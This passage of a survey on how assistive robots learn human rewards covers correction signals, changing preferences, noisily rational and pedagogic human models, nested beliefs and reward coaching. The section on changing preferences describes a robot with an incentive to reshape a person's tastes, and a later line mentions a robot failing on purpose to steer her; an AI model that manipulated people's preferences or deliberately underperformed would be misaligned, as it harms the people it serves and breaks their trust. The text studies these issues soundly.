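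*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses features that the robot doesn't yet have. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the push also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop. The paper's system lets her instead leave the robot's movement unchanged and move the laptop in a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. Only the laptop has changed, so the correction must be about the laptop. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the programs learned from pushes alone that the laptop was what mattered, but one did when it learned from edits to the scene. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear whether other people would find editing the scene natural. They also had to list properties such as "open" and "fragile" by hand, so the robot still can't learn about a property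 they didn't list.

It is hard to check whether a learned reward is right because nobody can directly observe how a person values a robot's behaviour. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections by 120 people to learn these values, and tested the result by how well it identified a person's goal and predicted when they would step in. How people corrected the robot was particularly useful for identifying the goal, while the robot's behaviour before they stepped in was useful for predicting corrections. Combining the two worked well on both tests. This is good evidence that the learned values are useful, but a reward that misrepresents what people value could pass the same tests.

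### When her preferences change

Chan and colleagues note that people's preferences change with time and experience, although most methods assume they stay fixed. Their own model keeps the reward fixed and changes only what the person knows about it. An observer can't easily tell a change in reward from a change in knowledge. Someone who switches from tea to coffee may have discovered that she always preferred coffee, or her taste may have changed. Her earlier choices were mistakes in the first case but right at the time in the second.

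If her tastes really change, a shared reward no longer determines whether the robot should serve her old tastes or her new ones. The problem is worse when the robot can cause the change. In the glass and pan example, suppose handling the glass is worth 5 to her at first. If the robot insists on taking the glass, she takes the pan for two rounds without enjoying it. After that, she has lost interest in the glass and likes doing the pan, which is now worth 5 to her. The table shows the totals over ten rounds.

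| Which reward counts | Robot leaves her the glass | Robot insists on the glass |
|---|---|---|
| The one she had at the start | 90 | 60 |
| The one she has in each round | 90 | 2 × 6 + 8 × 11 = 100 |
| The one she has at the end | 90 | 110 |

The robot should leave her the glass if her original reward counts and insist if either of the others does. If her current reward counts, the robot has an incentive to make her tastes easier to satisfy. If the original one counts forever, the robot will keep leaving her the glass long after she has lost interest in it for some other reason. More accurate inference can't settle which reward should count, because the robot in the example knows exactly what she wants in every round.

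The definition of an assistance game fixes θ, the parameter for the human's reward, at the start, so it doesn't allow for preferences that change during the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences shift between rounds, but their guarantee doesn't cover shifts that depend on earlier events in the game, as the shifts here do.

Some of the robot's influence on a person is welcome. If she lets the robot handle the glasses after seeing that it doesn't break them, she has learned a fact and would probably endorse the change. It is harder to say she would endorse it if she gave in because the robot kept getting to the glasses first. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a robot may be manipulating or overriding someone's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward. To apply this test, the robot would have to separate her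 reward from her decision rule, which is the original difficulty. The test also needs a fixed reward to judge her by, so it doesn't help when the reward itself has changed.

### What more data would solve

More observations of the same kind would solve few of these problems.

| Difficulty | Would more of the same data help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision rule is unknown | No | Assumptions about how people choose |
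| Several rewards fit a known decision rule | No | Watching her in different surroundings |
| She is still learning what she likes | Yes, if she tries every option | A robot that offers her untried options |
| She overlooked a feature on the list | Not if she keeps overlooking it | A question about that feature |
| The list leaves out a feature | It may reveal that something is missing | A way for her to add features |
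| Her preferences change | Only if the data is recent | A decision about which preferences count |

Wang and Fitzgerald describe one way to notice a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues had a robot estimate how well its current model could explain a person's correction. If none of the rewards the robot is considering explains the correction, it can learn less from that correction instead of forcing it to fit one of them.

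### How much the robot needs to know

A robot can keep a belief over many possible rewards instead of identifying one, and choose the action with the highest expected reward, as it does in an assistance game. This works well when the same actions are best under most of the likely rewards. But it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the robot gives equal probability to a reward and its exact opposite, every action has an expected reward of zero. The designer has to rule out perverse explanations of the person's behavior before the robot's belief can help it choose an action.

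The robot can also ask questions, and it should ask those whose answers could change what it does. In the example of the glass and the pan, if the glass matters to her half the time, an honest answer is worth 1 point per round, as much as watching her hand. If her preference stays the same for five rounds, the answer is worth 5 points in total, so the robot should ask as long as the question bothers her by less than that. If the robot already knows that she likes to handle the glass, but not whether this is worth 3 points to her or 9, asking which it is would give the robot a full bit of information but gain no points, because it should leave her the glass either way. Merker and colleagues' robot chooses questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty about the weights, so it could waste her time on a question like this.

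For this job, the robot only needs to know whether handling the glass is worth more than 2 points to her, not the exact figure or everything she values. Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever completely remove ambiguity and wrong human models from this kind of inference, "except possibly in very narrow domains." Unloading a dishwasher may be one of those domains.

Route planning is the most successful example so far. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system for Google Maps that learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It used 110 million trips to fit 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The rewards it learned were good enough for recommending routes, though this doesn't prove that they were the travellers' true rewards.

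A household robot would have far less data, perhaps a few hundred observations of one person. It could learn a few weights from these, especially if it also asked questions. Its designer would still have to choose which weights to include. A reward learned from unloading the dishwasher also might not apply well to cooking, because the person who likes to handle the glasses herself may be glad to let the robot chop the onions.

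## What the robot must assume about how the person chooses

Even if the robot knows the person's reward exactly, including that handling the glass is worth 5 points to her, it can't predict which item she will reach for, because her choice depends on what she expects the robot to do. If they choose at the same moment, the total is 9 points when she takes the glass and the robot takes the pan, 6 when they do the reverse, and 0 when they collide.

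| How she thinks about the robot | What she reaches for |
|---|---|
| She ignores it | The glass |
| She expects it to choose at random | The glass |
| She expects it to follow the task score and take the glass | The pan |

She should take the glass if she thinks the chance of the robot taking the pan is above 0.4, because at 0.4 her two choices are equally good (9 × 0.4 = 6 × 0.6). By the same calculation, the robot should take the pan if it thinks the chance of her taking the glass is above 0.4. Each needs a prediction of the other's choice, which the reward doesn't provide. In the house-building game, too, simulated players that maximised the correct reward predicted real players poorly.

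You et al. describe three ways for a designer to resolve this circularity. The robot can assume that the person acts independently of it, that she takes its behaviour into account up to some depth, or that both partners reason in the same way and arrive at the same joint plan. Planning for the task score relies on the third assumption, which is a strong one.

### Noisily rational people

Most human models in this field start with a noisily rational person. In state s, she chooses action a with probability

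P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ)),

where Q is the total reward she can expect after an action and the sum covers every action a′ open to her. The number β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. She chooses at random if β is 0, and almost always picks the best action if β is large. (Some papers divide by β instead, so a larger value means a noisier person.)

Suppose the person reaches first and the robot takes the other item. The pan is then worth 6, and the glass is worth 9 if it matters to her and 4 if it doesn't. The robot starts out treating both cases as equally likely, and she reaches for the glass.

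| β | Chance of this if the glass matters | Chance of this if it doesn't | Robot's new belief that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 27% | 75% |
| 1 | 95% | 12% | 89% |

The same movement can be weak or strong evidence of the person's reward, depending on β, which the designer often has to guess. Her choices reveal only the product of β and her reward, much as demonstrations revealed only the product of attention and weight in Merker and colleagues' model.

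How much a wrong β matters depends on how the robot infers the person's reward. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's reward from her orders, some of them mistaken, and may disobey them. If the robot acts on the single reward that best explains her orders, a wrong β doesn't change what it does, because the error only multiplies the estimated reward by a constant. If the robot starts with a belief about her reward and updates it, a wrong β can change its actions, because the robot then gives her orders too much or too little weight.

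A wrong list of features affects how much both kinds of robot obey. A robot whose list leaves out something the person cares about obeys her less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys her more. Milli and colleagues also found that a robot that looks for the best explanation of her orders should nearly always obey the first one, so if it would disobey that order, its list is probably missing something.

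People also act out of habit, which the formula doesn't include. Heitzig and Potham suggest a model in which the person follows a habit with some probability and is noisily rational otherwise. If she reaches for the glass out of habit 30% of the time and has a β of 1 the rest of the time, the robot's belief in the last row of the table rises only to 72%. They also don't assume that she predicts other people correctly.

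The right model of the human can change when the robot changes. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot helps, designers often assume that she is noisily rational and wants to make progress towards her goal with little effort, as in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026). But people steer differently when they can see the robot's belief about their goal. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 25 people online and 10 in person, and people gave the robot less input when a screen showed its belief.

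The revised model therefore multiplies the penalty for effort by the displayed probability of the person's goal. If she wants the fork and the screen gives it 90%, she has little reason to steer, but if the screen gives it 10%, she will push the joystick. The robot can then interpret a released joystick as agreement. In a further study with 12 people, a robot using this model needed fewer joystick inputs in all three kitchen tasks than robots using the standard model. It also took more control the longer people left the joystick alone, which may explain part of the reduction.

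### Planning for several possible people

You and colleagues used their simulated repair job to test how much noise a robot should expect in a person's choices. In the first pass, the person controls the robot too. They then have her choose only her own actions, noisily, with a temperature T that plays the role of 1/β. This gives a range of plausible behaviour for each of her two possible preferences, repairing the left device first or the right. The robot treats the two preferences as equally likely and plans its best response to the mixture. In the resulting plan, it waits at the left device and goes to the right device if it sees her heading there.

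The table shows how often the team finished the job. The rewards were the same in every row, and only the human model changed.

| Temperature the robot assumed | With simulated people | With ten real people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 14% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

Real people often forgot to fetch the spare part they needed. The robot that expected no mistakes had no plan for someone walking back to the toolbox, so it got stuck. The other two robots usually recovered. With simulated people, a robot that followed its half of the best joint plan never succeeded, and robots that planned for only one exact way of acting for each preference succeeded 3% of the time.

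The simulated people had a temperature of 0.5, which favours the last row. With ten real people, the difference between 81% and 75% may be due to chance. The study is good evidence that a robot should allow for mistakes. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because nobody gave the real participants a reason to prefer either device. Allowing for mistakes also makes planning much slower. On a grid of twelve cells, planning took under two minutes at a temperature of 0 and nearly two hours at 0.5.

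### Reading her actions literally

A noisily rational person may still ignore the robot or try to teach it. Researchers describe these possibilities as levels, where an agent at each level assumes that its partner is one level below (*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, 2026).

| Level | Agent | What the agent assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person who acts as if alone | Nothing about the robot |
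| 1 | A literal robot | She acts as if alone |
| 2 | A teaching human | The robot reads her literally |
| 3 | A robot that expects to be taught | She is teaching a literal robot |

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac use a building task to show what a literal robot can't learn. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The team gains 1 for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

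Let b be the robot's belief, before she moves, that she wants the low shape. If she acts as if alone and makes no mistakes, she always puts her block at the side when she wants the low shape. When she wants the tall one, she does so half the time, because either order works. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the low shape is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

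If b is 0.2, the new belief is 1/3. The robot expects to earn 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 by adding another block at the side and 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 by adding one on top, so it completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below 1/2. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, since the formula already assumes she makes no mistakes. This ceiling on what the robot can learn appears whenever every good action for one goal is also good for another. The ceiling is higher if the other goal has more good actions. For example, if the tall shape had ten equally good first moves, a block at the side would raise the belief from 0.2 to 0.71.

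### How expecting to be taught removes the ceiling

A teaching human thinks about how the literal robot will respond. In Lazarski and Fisac's model, she expects that robot to be noisily rational too, so it sometimes makes the wrong move, and does so more often when it is unsure. If she places a block on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape, but if she places one at the side, it is only two-thirds sure which shape she wants. The table shows her expected reward when b is 0.2 and the literal robot has a β of 1.

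| What she wants | She puts her block at the side | She puts her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

When she acted as if alone, she had no reason to prefer either order for the tall shape. Now she should start with the top, because that makes the robot more reliable afterwards. A robot that expects to be taught also works this out, so it takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. If she makes no mistakes, the robot builds the right shape for any nonzero starting value of b, however small.

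The robot learns less from a person who makes mistakes. In the same example, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the low shape to 0.95 if her β is 10, to 0.53 if β is 3, and to only 0.31 if β is 1. In the last case, the robot still builds the tall shape.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in a class of tasks they call action-separable. Two conditions must hold:

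- Each goal has its own best teaching actions, which are not best for any other goal.
- Teaching is free, so each of these actions is also part of a perfect plan for its goal.

The robot then learns the goal in one step, and computing the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each partner has. The first condition rules out tasks with more goals than actions, such as a kitchen with ten possible dishes and four actions available to the person. The second condition rules out the paperclip example, where the person gave up 0.02 of reward on her own turn to teach the robot.

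### What if she isn't teaching?

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argued that robots should use models of human cognition to work out what people want. But the model may be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for a robot to take a person literally when they are teaching, or to assume the person is teaching when they are acting as if alone.

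The building task gives one answer. The table shows the average reward if b is 0.2, that figure is accurate and nobody makes mistakes.

| | She acts as if alone | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that expects to be taught | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The 1.2 comes from people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side. The robot takes that start as a signal for the low shape and adds a second block at the side.

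Milli and Dragan prove that, in a common-payoff game, a robot that wrongly assumes a person acts as if alone does at least as well as one that wrongly expects her to teach. The literal robot, which assumes she acts as if alone, is the best response to a person who does, so no other robot would do better with her. Teaching the literal robot, by definition, works at least as well as ignoring it. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a literal robot with someone who acts as if alone, which in turn does at least as well as a robot that wrongly expects teaching.

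The proof doesn't give the probability of each mistake. In the table, the robot that expects to be taught does better on average if more than half of people teach. If b is above 1/3, the choice of robot makes no difference, because both respond to her in the same way.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved around a grid to reach a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible rewards. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned points for the moves of a learner who would watch them, and these people often visited several safe colours to show that they were safe. The researchers checked how often each robot identified the right reward.

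The robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, as the theory predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. It had done better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers didn't behave like the model. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of them. This variation explains only part of the result, because in simulations it lowered the robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot.

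A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help either. A model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals. Suppose one action always reveals the goal and another is ambiguous. Predicting exactly how often people take the revealing action doesn't help the robot infer the goal, but a small error about the ambiguous action can mislead the robot. Designers usually judge human models by how well they predict actions, so they may choose one that is worse for inferring goals.

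Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects to be taught responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the result. This is true in the building task. Someone who wants the low shape can't get it from the literal robot if b is below 1/3. She can get either shape from the robot that expects to be taught, and if she ends up with the wrong one, she could learn to start differently next time. But Lazarski and Fisac judge the robot by control instead of average reward, so their reply doesn't contradict the proof. It also rests on calculations, while the evidence against expecting to be taught includes data from real people.

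Whether the robot should take a person's actions literally or as signals probably depends on whether the same person will use it repeatedly. A one-time user is safer with a robot that takes actions literally, but an owner has time to learn which actions the robot treats as signals, if it treats them consistently.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A robot may also be unsure what the person believes about it. Woodward and Wood propose modelling a robot's lessons from a human teacher as an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). The hidden state in an ordinary POMDP describes the world, and an I-POMDP adds a model of the other agent, which may contain a model of the robot. The robot therefore tracks what the teacher believes about the task, what she thinks the robot believes about it, and so on.

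They expect useful behaviour to follow from this without special programming. The robot might interrupt to tell the teacher that it understands one step but not another. It might glance at her now and then so that she doesn't stop to check whether it is paying attention. It might also do nothing, to avoid interrupting a useful explanation.

The computation grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, the number of steps the robot looks ahead and the complexity of the state. If there are ten possible kinds of teacher and each could hold any of ten beliefs about the robot, there are 100 combinations to consider, and another level of nesting with ten possibilities makes 1,000. Looking ahead multiplies the work again. If the person and the robot each have six possible actions, there are 36 pairs of actions per step and 46,656 sequences of pairs over three steps.

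To predict the teacher, the robot must know what she expects it to do, which depends on what she thinks it expects from her. This chain produces a prediction only if it ends with an agent that chooses without modelling anyone else, such as an ordinary POMDP planner. Every prediction further up the chain depends on how that agent is assumed to choose. In the building task, that agent was a person who acts as if alone, and a block at the side could become a signal for the low shape only because of how that person would behave.

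Woodward and Wood leave open how deeply beliefs should be nested, what the innermost model should be and what objective the robot should have. They also concede that people often don't maximise expected reward. So although nested beliefs can improve a robot's predictions about a person, they don't determine what the joint reward should be.

For most people, the robot probably needs only a shallow model of how they reason about others. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that people sometimes reason three or four levels deep in simple number games, but some struggle with the second level when payoffs are complicated. Training can improve this. Biswas and colleagues stop at the second level in their cooking game for similar reasons, and train their program in stages because the exact calculation would be intractable. Their method assumes that partners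 adapt by reasoning about each other, which they acknowledge people don't always do. They also cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, so the robot must assume something about how people adapt.

Robots can also use nested beliefs without planning over them. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a program a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as "red in the first, blue in the second, green in either". The teacher places one card at a time, and the program responds by stating what it has learned. Many teachers would probably keep placing red and blue cards, which seem typical of the rule, and forget to show that shape and number don't matter.

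The program keeps several models of the teacher, with and without such biases, and estimates what she thinks it has learned. If her belief is wrong, the program gives her feedback. For example, it might tell her that she seems to be trying to teach it that shape matters, but that the rule could still be about the cards' fill. Among 30 people, this feedback led to significantly more informative card choices than feedback from programs that didn't model the teacher's beliefs. The other programs could also make two statements at a time, so the amount of feedback doesn't explain the difference.

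### When she has the wrong picture of the reward

The person can also be wrong about the reward itself. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot corrected such mistakes by failing on purpose, but a robot that can talk has a cheaper way. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, start from a robot that knows the full reward and a person who may know only parts of it. The robot works in three steps:

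1. For each combination of parts she might know, it computes how she would act, and finds the combination that best fits what she has done.
2. It simulates how the job would end if she continued like this, and how it would end if she learned one more part.
3. It tells her about the part that would help most, if the benefit outweighs the cost of interrupting.

They tested the explanations with 26 people, who each filled a six-by-six board with coloured blocks together with a robot arm. No colour could appear twice in a row or touch itself, even diagonally. When a player was about to place a block that would make the board impossible to complete, the robot warned her. In one group it said only that the move would lead to failure. In the other it also named the rule that she would end up breaking. (Players who made no such mistake heard neither.)

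Eight of the ten players who heard only the warning went ahead and lost the game, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. Several in the first group said they hadn't trusted the robot because their move looked valid. Of the two who lost despite hearing the reason, one had been too absorbed to listen and the other had begun to see the robot as a competitor. Players also found the robot more helpful when it gave reasons.

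This is good evidence for giving reasons, even with such small groups. It is weaker evidence that the robot can identify which part of the reward a person doesn't know. Both groups had the same system for detecting mistakes, and everyone had learned the rules and solved short test puzzles beforehand. The players probably knew the rules and failed to look far enough ahead. An explanation fixes that problem too, but the model wrongly represents it as a gap in their knowledge of the reward.

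The method also quickly becomes impractical, because a reward with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations: eight for the three parts in this game, but more than a million for 20. It considers only parts that the person has missed, so, as Tabrez and colleagues note, it can't represent someone who believes in a reward that doesn't exist.

It also can't represent a person who has her own reward, so if she takes the glass because she enjoys handling it, the robot will keep explaining that the team would score more if she took the pan.
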